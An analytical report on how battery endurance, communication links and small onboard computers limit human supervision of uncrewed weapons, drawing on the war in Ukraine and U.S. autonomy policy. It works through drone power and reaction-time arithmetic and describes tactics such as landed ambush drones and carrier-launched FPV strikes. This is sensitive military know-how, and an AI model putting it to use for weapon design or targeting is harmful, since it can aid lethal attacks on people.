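# How power and endurance limits shape the degree of autonomy in military robots

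## What autonomy and supervision mean for an uncrewed weapon

An uncrewed weapon is an armed vehicle or a munition with no person aboard. Someone may steer it by radio for its whole journey, or its software may do some or nearly all of the work. Armies have used such weapons for decades, but the war in Ukraine has made them common. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), puts drones' share of strike missions there at roughly 80 percent on both sides.

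Most uncrewed weapons are small, carry little energy and a modest computer, and often lose contact with their operators. A common argument is that these limits take decisions away from people, since a weapon out of contact must either act on its own or fail. Testing that argument requires specifying which decisions are at stake, because a single strike involves several.

### The functions of a strike

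Autonomy is the ability to perform a given function, such as navigating or choosing a target, without a person's input at that moment. A strike consists of about eight functions, each of which can be performed by either a person or a program.

| Function | How a person does it | How software does it |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | Decides to send the weapon and releases it | Releases it when a preset condition holds |
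| Navigate | Steers by the camera picture or a map | Follows a route by satellite position or by landmarks |
| Search | Looks over an area through the camera | Covers a set area and scans each image |
| Recognise | Judges that a shape is a tank | Matches the shape to a class from its training data |
| Select | Picks this tank and not the one beside it | Ranks the candidates by fixed criteria |
| Approve | Gives the order to strike | Proceeds once the criteria hold |
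| Steer in | Holds the aim by hand until impact | Tracks the marked object from image to image |
| Abort | Breaks off on seeing, say, a civilian | Breaks off on losing the target or leaving a set area |

A weapon can perform one function in this table autonomously and depend on a person for another. One drone may fly itself for an hour and then wait for a person to choose the target, while another may need a skilled pilot for the whole approach and steer itself only over the last few hundred metres. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 CSIS study that draws on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, reports that Ukrainian companies sell recognition or navigation as separate modules. Each module is a compact chip with its software and sometimes a camera. Companies fit the same module to a small drone or to a gun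 turret on a ground vehicle, and a person still decides whether to engage.

Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian attack on airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, combined human control and autonomous functions within one flight. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, operators picked the final target groups on their screens. The drones' software could correct the flight path after the radio signal dropped, and identify and prioritise targets through the camera.

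These functions depend on one another, though. If software shows the operator only the objects it has recognised, the operator can choose only from those objects. A person can abort an attack only while the communication link works, so when software steers a weapon to its target after the link is lost, only the software can abort the attack, if it has been designed to do so.

An uncrewed weapon can have hardly any autonomy. In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi north of Kharkiv, Ukrainian forces attacked with dozens of ground vehicles and drones and no infantry. CSIS calls it the first fully unmanned operation of its kind, but says people operated the machines by remote control throughout.

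### Three categories in American policy

The most widely used definitions come from the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a directive that dates from 2012. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update it. Under the 2023 text, a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous system designed to let an operator step in and stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The 2012 definition of an autonomous system said "human operator", and Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the revision dropped "human". This changes little, since the glossary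 defines an operator as a person.

The semi-autonomous category is broad. The U.S. Department of Defense includes in it weapons whose software finds and tracks potential targets, points them out to the operator, times the shot and steers the weapon to the target, as long as the operator decides what to engage. It also includes "fire and forget" missiles that pick up their target only after launch, provided the crew's procedures make it as likely as possible that the seeker will find only what the operator selected when it switches on. Software may therefore perform six or seven of the eight functions while the weapon remains semi-autonomous. The directive does not cover munitions that an operator guides by hand, which on a plain reading excludes a drone flown by a pilot all the way into its target.

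The definition depends heavily on the phrase "specific target group", which covers a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. *Just Security* gives a hypothetical case in which reconnaissance finds a tank formation and a brigade launches a swarm of drones against it 20 minutes later. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to hide. If the drones then hunt for single tanks nearby, it is unclear from the definition whether they are still attacking the group that the commander selected. The case matters for weapons with long flight times because a person's selection becomes outdated while the weapon travels.

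Public debate mostly uses different terms. A person is "in the loop" if the weapon strikes only after that person approves, and "on the loop" if it strikes unless that person stops it. "Out of the loop" means that nobody can approve or stop the strike. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, matches these phrases to semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons, which is useful but unofficial. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted before the policy's 2023 revision that "human in the loop" never appears in Pentagon policy, which neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a person in the loop.

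For a weapon that may lose its link, the practical difference between a human "in" the loop and one "on" the loop is whether the weapon can strike without hearing from its operator. A weapon that needs approval does not strike if contact fails before approval arrives, but one that needs only the absence of a veto carries on and is unsupervised while the link is down, even if it was designed to be supervised.

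These categories depend on what the operator does and, as the Congressional Research Service stresses, hardly at all on how advanced the technology is. *Just Security* gives the example of the Israeli Harpy, which from the early 1990s could detect, attack and destroy radar emitters, and was arguably an autonomous weapon in the Pentagon's sense long before modern image recognition. By contrast, the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target. The same aircraft could fall into any of the three categories, depending on its settings and orders.

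### A loose word

Ukraine has no legal or policy definition of autonomy or of an autonomous weapon. CSIS found that Ukrainian sources often use "autonomous" for any uncrewed platform, or for one with a basic automatic function such as navigation. So a Ukrainian report of an "autonomous" drone may describe one that a soldier flew by remote control.

The Pentagon also uses the word "autonomous" fairly loosely outside its own directive. It is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which will bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one headquarters, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The officials in charge describe the command's mission as building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", and much of that equipment need not select a target by itself.

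Experts also disagree about what a weapon must do to count as autonomous. A 2026 CSIS paper says that real onboard autonomy means a person gives the system a goal and the system plans its route, navigates without satellite signals, finds and identifies the target and chooses how to strike it. The paper concludes that nobody has fielded such a system, although Russia's V2U drone has come closest, but a few pages later it describes Russia as "already fielding fully autonomous systems". *Just Security* treats the V2U as an example of an autonomous weapon, based on reports that it can select and engage targets without an operator. Part of this disagreement is about evidence, but much of it is about the meaning of "autonomous". The Pentagon's definition covers only selecting and engaging targets, so a fairly crude machine can meet it.

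### What supervision needs

Supervision means that a person watches a system during its mission and has the information, time and communications link needed to change what it does. It is narrower than human judgment as the United States uses the term. According to the Congressional Research Service, human judgment over the use of force does not require manual control of the weapon and covers broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use it. A commander can exercise that judgment before launch and then be unable to supervise the flight.

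To supervise an uncrewed vehicle, a person needs to receive information from it, usually video along with its position and condition. The person must also be able to send it commands, even if the only command is to stop. The U.S. Department of Defense's design rules cover both, requiring the operator's interface to give transparent feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

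Supervision also requires attention, which can take several people even for one uncrewed weapon. CSIS counts three to six people for a typical strike by one small drone in Ukraine: a pilot, someone watching the sensor and jamming feeds, an engineer for the payload, and a commander who decides on the engagement. They work tired and under stress. Automation can free some of them, but it also gives armies a reason to assign more vehicles to each remaining operator. An operator who divides a minute equally among ten drones can watch each for six seconds.

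The operator also needs time to act. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 28 metres a second. If the video delay, the operator's reaction and the return signal together take two seconds, the drone moves more than 50 metres between an event and the response. An abort command prompted by something that happens in the last 50 metres before impact therefore arrives too late.

More autonomy in one function can give a person more time to carry out another. CSIS reports that Ukrainian recognition software now works at an average of one kilometre in combat, up from 300 metres. At the same 100 kilometres an hour, the time between recognition and impact rises from about 11 seconds to 36. The operator can use the extra time to check the target if the software waits for approval, but otherwise the longer range only lets the weapon commit to an attack earlier.

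### Three limits and five kinds of vehicle

A vehicle's endurance is its stored energy divided by the power it draws, so a small battery limits how long anyone can watch, think or change course. The radio and the computer draw on the same battery. The communications link carries images to the operator and commands to the vehicle. Jamming, distance, hills or water can cut it, and a crew may switch it off to avoid detection.

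A broken link to the operator gives a reason to hand functions to software, but the vehicle's compute budget limits which functions the software can perform well. This budget is the processing a vehicle can carry within its limits of weight, power, heat and price. A vehicle can easily be too cut off for a person to supervise while its software is too simple to be trusted alone. Ukrainian developers have adapted to small computers by training small models on small datasets for cheap chips.

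The effect of each limit depends on the vehicle. An FPV (first-person-view) drone is a small aircraft, usually battery-powered with four rotors, that an operator steers using live video from its camera. A longer-range strike drone is typically a winged aircraft with a fuel engine that flies hundreds of kilometres to its target, often using coordinates that someone chose before launch. Russia sent about 5,300 Shahed-type drones and 222 missiles against Ukrainian cities in October 2025, according to CSIS. A loitering munition waits or searches over an area and destroys itself when it strikes. An uncrewed ground vehicle runs on wheels or tracks and can save energy by standing still, but hills, buildings and trees easily block its radio. An underwater vehicle has the worst connection because seawater absorbs radio waves within a short distance, and sound, the usual substitute, carries little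 data and travels slowly.

### Compulsion or choice

Dependence on a communications link is the best support for the argument from necessity. CSIS calls the link a tether and writes that most uncrewed systems become "scrap" once it is severed. That claim is too broad for drones that fly to preset coordinates, but it describes FPV drones well. If an army has to strike where no signal gets through, it must either let the weapon do more on its own or abandon the strike.

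But armies usually have other options. They can add a relay aircraft, fly shorter missions, assign more operators, attack only targets that a person has already selected, or accept that some weapons will turn back or crash. Each of these adds expense, reduces range or means missing some opportunities. *Just Security* argues more generally that a weapon's autonomy depends on both its capacity to act and the choice to let it, but concedes that the restraints are often a response to remaining technical weaknesses.

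Power and endurance limits might compel armies to supervise less, or they might only make it easier to choose to. The line between the two isn't sharp, since a force short of soldiers and money may be unable to use an alternative that requires too much of either. If the limits compel armies, forces that face the same jamming with similar equipment should end up handing the same functions to software. If armies are choosing, their practice should vary with their policies and their tolerance for error, and they should also hand over functions that a person could still perform over a working link.

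## How stored energy limits the time for a human decision

A rotor drone has to push air downwards constantly to stay up, which takes so much power that its battery lasts only minutes. Those minutes have to cover the flight out, the search and the attack as well as the operator's decision.

### The power needed to hover

To hover, a drone must produce an upward thrust equal to its weight, mg, where m is its mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Its rotors do this by drawing in still air and throwing it down. If the air has density ρ and passes at speed v through rotors that sweep a total area A, the rotors move a mass ρAv of air each second. The work they do on the air must equal the kinetic energy the air gains, which is true only if the air speeds up to 2v below the rotors. The thrust is the mass of air per second times its final speed, or 2ρAv². Setting that equal to mg gives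 v, and multiplying the thrust by v gives the ideal power:

P = (mg)^1.5 / √(2ρA)

The power a drone needs rises faster than its weight. A drone that is 10 percent heavier needs about 15 percent more power on the same rotors. Bigger rotors reduce the power needed, but only in inverse proportion to the square root of their area, and they make the drone harder to fly between trees or through a window.

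Real drones draw about twice the power they would need if their propellers and motors were perfectly efficient. In *Range, Endurance, and Optimal Speed Estimates for Multicopters*, Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza (2021) put typical propellers at 50 to 70 percent efficiency and motors at about 75 percent, so 38 to 53 percent of the battery's output does useful work. Endurance depends on this real power draw and on the battery's usable energy, which is less than its rated capacity, partly because a battery delivers less when drained quickly. Their endurance estimates for six commercial drones were mostly within 10 percent of the manufacturers' figures, which ranged from 18 to 46 minutes.

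Payload shortens these times sharply. Boroujerdian, Genc and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Compute in Autonomous Aerial Vehicles*, cite a case in which about 1.3 kilograms of extra load cut endurance to a quarter. The formula gives a cut of that size for a drone that weighs a little under 0.9 kilograms without the load. A bigger battery also adds weight. According to *Flying batteries* (2019), hovering time increases with battery size only until the battery makes up two-thirds of the total mass, after which each added cell shortens it. In a drone that also has to lift a warhead, the battery will usually make up a much smaller share.

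### A 3-kilogram quadcopter

A generic 3-kilogram quadcopter with 142 watt-hours of usable energy can hover at sea level for about 18.8 minutes. (A watt-hour is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour.) Its four rotors are each 0.254 metres across and sweep about 0.2 square metres in total. Hovering would ideally take about 227 watts, but at an overall efficiency of 50 percent it takes about 453 watts, which uses up the 142 watt-hours in 0.313 hours.

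At 20 metres a second, the drone takes 8.3 minutes to reach a target area 10 kilometres away. If cruising takes the same power as hovering, it can stay there for about 10.5 minutes if it doesn't have to return, or about 2 minutes if it does.

These figures are a little optimistic. Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza found that a drone flying at its best speed for range draws about 9 percent more power than when hovering, and 20 metres a second is faster than the best-range speed they calculated for any of their six drones. If cruising takes 13 percent more power than hovering, the example drone cannot make the round trip. The following table shows how modest changes affect the margin, with all times in minutes.

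| Case | Total hovering time | Left at 10 km, one way | Left at 10 km, with return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 18.8 | 10.5 | 2.1 |
| Cruising takes 10% more power than hovering | 18.8 | 9.6 | 0.5 |
| Overall efficiency of 45% | 16.9 | 8.6 | 0.3 |
| 1 kg of extra load | 12.2 | 3.9 | Cannot return |
| 20% more energy at the same weight | 22.6 | 14.2 | 5.9 |
| Twice the energy at the same weight | 37.6 | 29.3 | 20.9 |

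Because the journey takes a fixed number of minutes, the time left for a decision varies by a much larger percentage than the total endurance.

### Wings, fuel and better batteries

A winged aircraft gets its lift from moving forward, so its propeller only has to overcome drag. Suppose a 3-kilogram winged drone produces ten times as much lift as drag, which is plausible for a small aircraft. At 20 metres a second it needs about 59 watts of ideal power, or 118 watts at 50 percent efficiency. The same battery then lasts 72 minutes and carries the drone about 87 kilometres. But the drone cannot hover to look at something and has to circle instead.

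Designers have also tried to combine rotors and wings. According to UNITED24 Media, a modified FPV quadcopter in Ukraine has wings that provide part of its lift, so it needs less energy to stay up and can reach targets farther behind Russian lines.

Using fuel instead of batteries also extends flight time. Petrol holds roughly 12,000 watt-hours of heat per kilogram. Even if a small engine loses 80 to 90 percent of that, it still delivers about ten times as much mechanical work per kilogram of fuel as a battery can supply per kilogram. A winged aircraft with a fuel engine can therefore fly for many hours. Rotor aircraft can also run on fuel, like the petrol-engined quadrotor in *Towards Long-endurance Flight* (2017), but rotors need far more power than a wing to carry the same weight.

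The battery figure in this comparison, about 240 watt-hours per kilogram, comes from *Design Automation and Optimization Methodology for Electric Multicopter UAVs* (2019) and describes the lithium-polymer batteries that most small drones used at the time. At that density, the battery needed to store the example drone's energy weighs about 0.6 kilograms, a fifth of the aircraft's weight. In the early 2020s, a team that included the American engineering company Draper set out to triple battery life for drones and sensors. In Draper's *A Short Battery Life is A Drone's Worst Enemy*, one of the company's engineers said that even doubling it was "well beyond" the performance of commercial batteries, though within developers' reach.

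For the next few years, it is safer to assume that batteries will improve by perhaps a fifth than that they will double in capacity. A gain of a fifth would add less than four minutes to the example drone's total endurance, but it would nearly triple the time at the target if the drone has to return. Modest progress in batteries could therefore relieve much of the time pressure on an operator, but armies may well use the gain for a heavier warhead or a longer flight instead.

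### The deadline on finding and approving a target

Battery life most clearly limits the time for a human decision when a crew launches a drone before finding a target. Chivers (2025), who reported from the front in Ukraine, describes an attack drone that flew into Russia and began looking for a target with about five minutes of battery left. Its pilot was several miles away. In those five minutes the crew had to find something, identify it, decide whether to attack it and carry out the attack. An analyst at RSI Europe, a drone manufacturer, similarly says that the operator of an ordinary FPV drone "must find a target quickly" because the drone is already in the air. The analyst was arguing for another kind of drone, but Chivers's account supports the point.

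According to a stronger version of this claim on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-education site, a single FPV drone pilot finds the target, decides and strikes, perhaps within seconds, with no second trained person to check the decision. This describes some units better than others, since several people usually share the work of a strike in Ukraine. The battery also explains only part of the time pressure, because a fast drone hits its target within seconds of the pilot recognizing it, however much charge is left.

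Often the crew knows the target before the drone takes off. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who served for six months on a Ukrainian FPV team, writes in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025) that the vast majority of the team's sorties went against targets that another weapon had already hit. A navigator guided the pilot and could usually see pictures from other drones tracking the target. In the best conditions, the team needed about 15 minutes from request to strike. In sorties like these, the battery limits the time to confirm and hit the target, but not the time to choose it. Jajcay reports that batteries often died in flight, but he considers the unreliable radio link by far the greatest obstacle.

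An army that wants more time over a target can also send another drone. In *Feasibility of an Extended-Duration Aerial Platform Using Autonomous Multi-Rotor Vehicle Swapping*, a thesis at the U.S. Naval Postgraduate School, Williams (2017) connected three commercial quadcopters to a laptop that monitored their batteries and launched a replacement whenever one ran low. The software took over launching and navigation, and after four swaps it had kept a drone over the area for 54 minutes, compared with about 10 for a single aircraft. An observer would have had about five times as long to look. The test involved no jamming or enemy fire, and it ended when the charged batteries ran out. *Staging energy sources to extend flight time of a multirotor UAV* (2020) analyses a simpler method, in which a drone drops each empty battery to reduce its weight.

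There is much less evidence that the deadline has led armies to let software choose targets, and for now the link is mostly an inference. The Australian Army Research Centre finds that people still make decisions about lethal action even where software handles navigation or points out possible targets. One Russian claim does connect battery life with less supervision. According to the Institute for the Study of War, a source in Russia's defence industry told the state news agency TASS that new software lets one operator switch between several FPV drones while the others fly in a cruise mode that saves battery. But the source presented the system as a way to increase firepower and shorten training, so saving energy seems to have been a side benefit.

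A longer-lasting battery would give pilots more time to decide, but it would not guarantee more restraint, because a pilot may intend to hit a civilian. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, counted 117 Russian FPV strikes on civilian targets between August and December 2025, in a sample it describes as illustrative. It concludes that many were deliberate, since the pilots could see what they were about to hit. *Russian drone pilot had 15 seconds to look his target in the eye* (Bellini, 2026) reports on one such attack, on a young civilian. Russian military channels celebrated it as the killing of enemy forces until independent monitors recognised that the footage showed an attack on a civilian.

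### Drones that nobody expects back

The example drone has enough energy for 10.5 minutes at the target, but flying home uses the energy for 8.3 of those minutes. An army willing to lose the drone can search about five times as long or attack from twice the distance, which is an energy argument for expendable drones.

Price is probably the larger reason. Jajcay puts the materiel for one FPV sortie at about $500, and the Institute for the Study of War estimates that Russia made around two million FPV drones in 2025 and Ukraine nearly three million. Small drones can be reused despite their limited batteries. DW's *Russia: Hunting humans in Ukraine with drones* notes that FPV drones that drop a munition often return to their operator. Some longer-range drones can now be reused too. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's $50,000 suicide drones can now skip the suicide part* reports that Ukraine has armed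 winged one-way drones with rockets so they can attack, return and fly again. These drones have far more endurance than a quadcopter, but they cost a hundred times as much as one of Jajcay's sorties, so crews have good reason to recover them.

A force spends little on a vehicle it will use once, and this can weaken supervision. To keep costs down, Jajcay's drones had no compass, satellite receiver or inertial navigation, and the pilot relied on knowledge of the terrain and spoken directions. The drones sent unencrypted analogue video over a few crowded frequencies. The savings are well documented, but it is only an inference that short endurance caused them. A force that wanted millions of drones would look for cheap parts even if batteries lasted all day.

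A one-way flight also gives the pilot less reason to hold back. NV's *Russian drones use fiber optics for deadly ambush tactics* (2025) points out that a standard FPV drone has to hit something at the end of its flight. If the pilot breaks off and finds no other target, the drone is lost anyway.

Whether the pilot can go round for a second look depends on how much flight time is to spare. A loop of one kilometre takes 50 seconds at 20 metres a second. A drone with ten minutes to spare has time for this, but the loop would use about 40 percent of the two minutes available to a drone that must return. Jajcay also says FPV drones cannot really hover, fly slowly or linger above a target, and those that trail a fibre-optic cable cannot circle without risking a tangle. These constraints give a pilot a motive to strike a doubtful target before the battery runs out, though we can only infer how often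 pilots act on it.

### Landing to wait

A drone uses far less power on the ground because it doesn't have to keep itself in the air. According to DroneXL (2025), an FPV drone uses more than 100 watts in flight and about 5 watts on the ground with its camera running. The heavier drone in the example uses as much energy in one minute of hovering as in an hour and a half of watching from the ground.

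Both armies in Ukraine now use this difference. Crews land a drone beside a road and wait for a vehicle to pass. In April 2025 a Ukrainian member of parliament told Radio NV that Russian drones were flying 10 kilometres to lie in wait this way. Ukrinform's *'Wait-mode drones' can remain dangerous for more than one day* quotes an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, who says that a waiting drone with a standard battery can remain dangerous for more than 24 hours in power-saving mode. RSI Europe's analyst says users normally need only four to eight hours, and that the extra equipment limits the method to more valuable targets. Some Russian drones carry small solar panels. Small Wars Journal's *Solar-powered ambush drones can wait for targets like land mines* (2025), which summarises a *New Scientist* article, says that these drones can wait indefinitely.

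So far, landing the drone to wait seems to have given operators more time while leaving the decision to them. Militarnyi's *Ambush Revealed* describes an operator who watches the area and activates the drone when a target comes into range. Charter97's *The AFU Showed How They Trapped The Russian Military In A Trap* (2026) describes a Ukrainian ambush in which a separate reconnaissance drone spots the vehicle and the waiting drone then takes off. The crew no longer has to find a target before the battery runs down, but it still has to judge a moving vehicle quickly once one appears, and the battery limits its time again after take-off.

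The long wait could still become a reason to use more software. A camera and a video transmitter draw power while they run, and a person who watches an empty road for eight hours may lose concentration. Turning off the camera saves energy, but then something else has to notice the target. RSI Europe's analyst expects later versions to use computer vision to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. A person would still select the target if such software only alerted the operator, but if it also launched the attack, the drone would work much like a land mine that can chase its victim. The *New Scientist* article also compares the drones to mines. In it, the analyst Robert Bunker says that a drone can sprint to its target "when it acquires its target". He doesn't specify whether a person or a program acquires it, but in the accounts from Ukraine a person does.

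### How a short battery restrains the weapon

Short battery life also limits the harm an unsupervised weapon can do. Unless it lands to save energy, the example drone can stay active for less than 19 minutes, whatever its software does, and in still air it can travel at most about 23 kilometres from its launch point. The winged version can travel 87 kilometres. Because the area within reach grows with the square of the distance, it increases from roughly 1,600 to 24,000 square kilometres, so anyone who launches the winged drone has to know far more about who might be in its path. Proposals for legal limits on autonomous weapons also address how long they may act and over what area.

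A drone's limited range can also help investigators work out who carried out an attack. Experts told DW reporters investigating drone attacks on civilians in the Ukrainian town of Beryslav that an FPV drone could fly up to 15 kilometres before it lost power or signal. The reporters used that limit to narrow down the stretch of Russian-held riverbank from which the attacks had come.

However, the limit on distance is loosening. In July 2026, RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, still put the range of short-range FPV drones at a few dozen kilometres and treated intermediate-range strike drones as a separate class. Mukhina (2026) reports in *Ukraine has wrecked more than 100,000 Russian vehicles by hitting the roads* that the Baton, a new Ukrainian winged drone, has a stated range of 90 kilometres. But UNITED24 Media has since described a strike by an FPV quadcopter more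 than 100 kilometres away, without a carrier aircraft. At 20 metres a second, flying 100 kilometres takes 83 minutes, more than four times the endurance of the example drone.

Carrier aircraft also extend the reach of ordinary FPV drones. The Institute for the Study of War reports that Russia used this method to hit a dormitory in Kharkiv, more than 35 kilometres from the front, in October 2025. Russia has since begun to use Gerbera drones, which can fly 300 to 600 kilometres, as carriers.

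A carrier can take a small drone farther, but the drone still has only a few minutes of flight once it separates. Landing to wait extends the mission by hours or days but adds no range. A drone that did both could reactivate far behind the front a day after its release, when the people on the road might be quite different from those its crew had expected. Because the battery would no longer end the mission within minutes, somebody would have to decide in advance when the drone must switch itself off.

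## What a small onboard computer can and cannot decide

A typical small drone has a flight controller, a simple processor that adjusts the motors up to a thousand times a second to keep the aircraft stable. It isn't powerful enough to interpret camera images, so the drone needs a second, larger computer to recognise or follow an object without help. That computer uses electricity and adds weight, and the time it takes to process an image limits how fast the drone can safely fly.

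### What a computer costs in flight time

Suppose the 3-kilogram quadcopter, which can hover for 18.8 minutes, carries a computer that draws 10 watts, a realistic figure. In tests for *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026), a program that finds small objects in aerial pictures drew 11.4 watts on Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer board. *Resource-Constrained UAV-Based Weed Detection for Site-Specific Management on Edge Devices* (2026) lists 7 to 15 watts for the Orin Nano and 15 to 60 watts for a larger Nvidia board.

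The table shows what happens if the computer adds 10 watts, 200 grams or both. The hover formula gives the extra power needed to lift the weight.

| Added load | Power in hover | Total minutes | Minutes left at 10 km, one way | Minutes left at 10 km, with return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 453 W | 18.8 | 10.5 | 2.1 |
| 10 W | 463 W | 18.4 | 10.1 | 1.7 |
| 200 g | 499 W | 17.1 | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| 10 W and 200 g | 509 W | 16.7 | 8.4 | 0.1 |

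The example drone uses more power to carry its computer than to run it. It needs about 23 watts to lift each extra 100 grams, so running a 10-watt computer takes as much power as carrying 44 grams of extra weight. Much of a computer's weight can come from its cooling. Krishnan, Wan and colleagues (2022) calculate in *Roofline Model for UAVs* that a 30-watt board needs a 162-gram heat sink, a block of metal that carries heat away, and that a 15-watt board needs one half as heavy. The example drone would spend slightly more power lifting either heat sink than running the board it cools.

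On the ground, the computer's power use matters much more. A waiting drone with its camera on draws about 5 watts, so the example battery would last about 28 hours. Running a 10-watt computer as well would reduce that to less than 10 hours. A designer who wants software to watch a road all day therefore has a strong reason to use a very simple program, or to wake the main computer only when something moves.

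In a 2019 study, Boroujerdian and colleagues made an early attempt to measure these effects together. They recorded a commercial quadcopter's power use in flight and compared four computers. The lightest was a 15-watt board that weighed 144 grams with its heat sink, and the heaviest was a 165-watt desktop processor that weighed 1.1 kilograms. The computer used 3 to 24 percent of the drone's total power.

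### Reaction time and safe speed

A faster computer can repay some of its cost by letting the drone fly faster without hitting things. Suppose a drone flying at speed v can first sense an obstacle at distance d. It travels a distance vT during its reaction time T, and then needs a further v²/2a to stop if it brakes at a rate a. It stops just in time if vT + v²/2a = d, which gives a maximum safe speed of:

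v = a(√(T² + 2d/a) − T)

If a drone brakes at 5 metres per second squared and senses obstacles 10 metres away, its maximum safe speed is 9.5 metres a second with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, and 6.2 with a reaction time of one second. Even an instant reaction would raise the limit only to 10, so there is little to gain from a computer that reacts in much less than a tenth of a second. Doubling the sensing distance would raise the safe speed with a one-second reaction time to 10 metres a second, so a camera that detects obstacles farther away can increase safe speed more than a faster computer.

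The reaction time includes more than the program's running time. *LiteVLA-H* (2026) lists the camera's exposure, data transfer, the flight controller's schedule and the response of the motors and airframe. If the drone takes a new picture only after it has finished processing the last one, it cannot detect an obstacle that appears just after a picture until it processes the next. In the worst case, this delay doubles the reaction time, as Boroujerdian and colleagues show.

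Krishnan and colleagues tested the formula by flying four quadcopters towards an obstacle three metres away. Its predictions of the safe speed were off by 5 to 10 percent. Making more than about ten decisions a second did not help these drones, because their weight and thrust then limited the safe speed. One weighed 1.62 kilograms, and its motors could lift only about 1.74 kilograms, which left little thrust for braking. According to the formula, adding 50 grams would cut its safe speed from 2.13 to 1.58 metres a second.

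A more powerful computer can make a drone slower. Krishnan and colleagues compared two computers for a small commercial drone, using the same navigation program. The 30-watt board could process 230 images a second and a tiny device that drew less than one watt could process 150, but the tiny device allowed a higher safe speed because it was much lighter. But they also found that chips designed only to save power can cut a very small drone's safe speed by more than three quarters, because such chips compute decisions too slowly.

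Boroujerdian and colleagues had found a similar balance by connecting a real computer board to a flight simulator and testing five tasks, including scanning a field, delivering a package and mapping an unknown area. More computing power made almost no difference to scanning, since the drone planned its route only once. For deliveries and mapping, where the drone had to keep interpreting its surroundings, it cut the time by up to about 85 percent. When they compared four computers on a one-kilometre delivery, a mid-range desktop processor gave the shortest flight and a 30-watt board used the least energy. The most powerful computer gave the longest flight and used the most energy.

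These studies are about avoiding collisions, but similar arithmetic applies when an attack drone has to break off an attack. At 20 metres a second, the example drone would need 40 metres to brake to a stop, plus 20 metres for every second its computer took to react. It might turn aside in less space, but a slower program would still have to detect a reason to abort from farther away.

Reaction times also vary during a flight. Butler, Stewart and colleagues (2026), in *Computing on the Fly*, a report by experts on non-military drones, warn that machine-learning software rarely has a guaranteed maximum response time. Heat makes this worse because a hot processor slows down. When Liao, Kondle and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing at the Edge*, ran an image-reading program on the main processor of a Raspberry Pi 5, a popular low-cost computer, the processor overheated after 14 to 17 minutes and its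 output slowed by about 24 percent, despite a fan and a room temperature of about 20°C. A separate accelerator chip avoided the problem.

### Using a computer on the ground

A drone with a good connection can send heavy processing to a bigger computer elsewhere. Boroujerdian and colleagues tried this with their mapping task. One simulated drone did all its processing on the 15-watt board, while the other sent its route planning to a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card. They used a fast local network to represent a future 5G connection. Planning ran three times faster with the remote computer, so the drone spent less time hovering while it waited for a route. This cut mission time by up to half and energy use by up to a factor of 1.3.

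Drone computers have improved since 2019, but the same trade-off remains. In *Cloud, Edge, or Split?* (2026), Azimi, Farahani and colleagues tested a small vision-language model, a program that answers questions about pictures. An answer took 2.76 seconds on a board suitable for a drone and 0.72 seconds on a server. With a good mobile connection, sending the picture to the server and getting an answer back took about 0.8 seconds. On a weak connection of about two megabits a second, it took 3.87 seconds, so the board was faster. The study measured speed and energy but not whether the answers were right.

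If jamming cuts the link, the drone loses its human supervisor and its most powerful computer, the remote one, at the same time. It then has only the software it carries.

Onboard computing could help a person stay involved when a link is weak but still working. In tests by Azimi and colleagues, pictures averaged 821 kilobytes and text answers about 10. A link too weak for live video might still carry a short description of a target to the operator and an approval back to the drone. But the operator would have to trust the software's description, with no picture to check it against.

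### Why following an object is easy

Once a person has marked an object on the screen, tracking software only has to find that patch of the picture in each new image. It can search a small area around the last position, and it doesn't need to identify the object. On the 15-watt board that Boroujerdian and colleagues used, a tracker took 18 milliseconds per image in real-time use. A program that searched whole images for objects took about 300 milliseconds.

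Designers often combine a slow program with a fast one. *SDG-Track* (2025) describes a system for following small, distant drones in which a large recognition program can examine 6.7 full-resolution images a second, and a light tracker follows the drones between those images. *GRaD-Nav++* (2025) describes a drone navigation system whose steering program takes about 30 milliseconds per step. Every tenth step takes more than 120 milliseconds because the drone also runs a larger program that analyses the camera image.

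A small onboard computer can track a target, but not always reliably. According to *Architecture and evaluation protocol for transformer-based visual object tracking in UAV applications* (2026), existing trackers either fail in complicated scenes or need too much computing power to run on a drone in real time. A tree or smoke can hide the target, and the tracker may then follow something similar instead.

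Even a tracker that works perfectly can steer a weapon into someone it should no longer attack. If the crew of a marked tank climbs out with raised hands, the tank's appearance doesn't change, so the tracker keeps following it. Noticing the crew requires another program or a person.

### Small models on cheap chips

Recognising a new target takes more computing than following a marked one, but Ukrainian developers have made recognition software fit on small computers by narrowing the task. According to CSIS, a Ukrainian defence ministry team found that several small models, each trained on one type of footage, analysed drone video more accurately than a single large model. A drone manufacturer can ask the ministry for footage that matches its camera and usual flying height, and train its software on it within a secure system. Small models are also quick to retrain when the enemy changes its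 camouflage.

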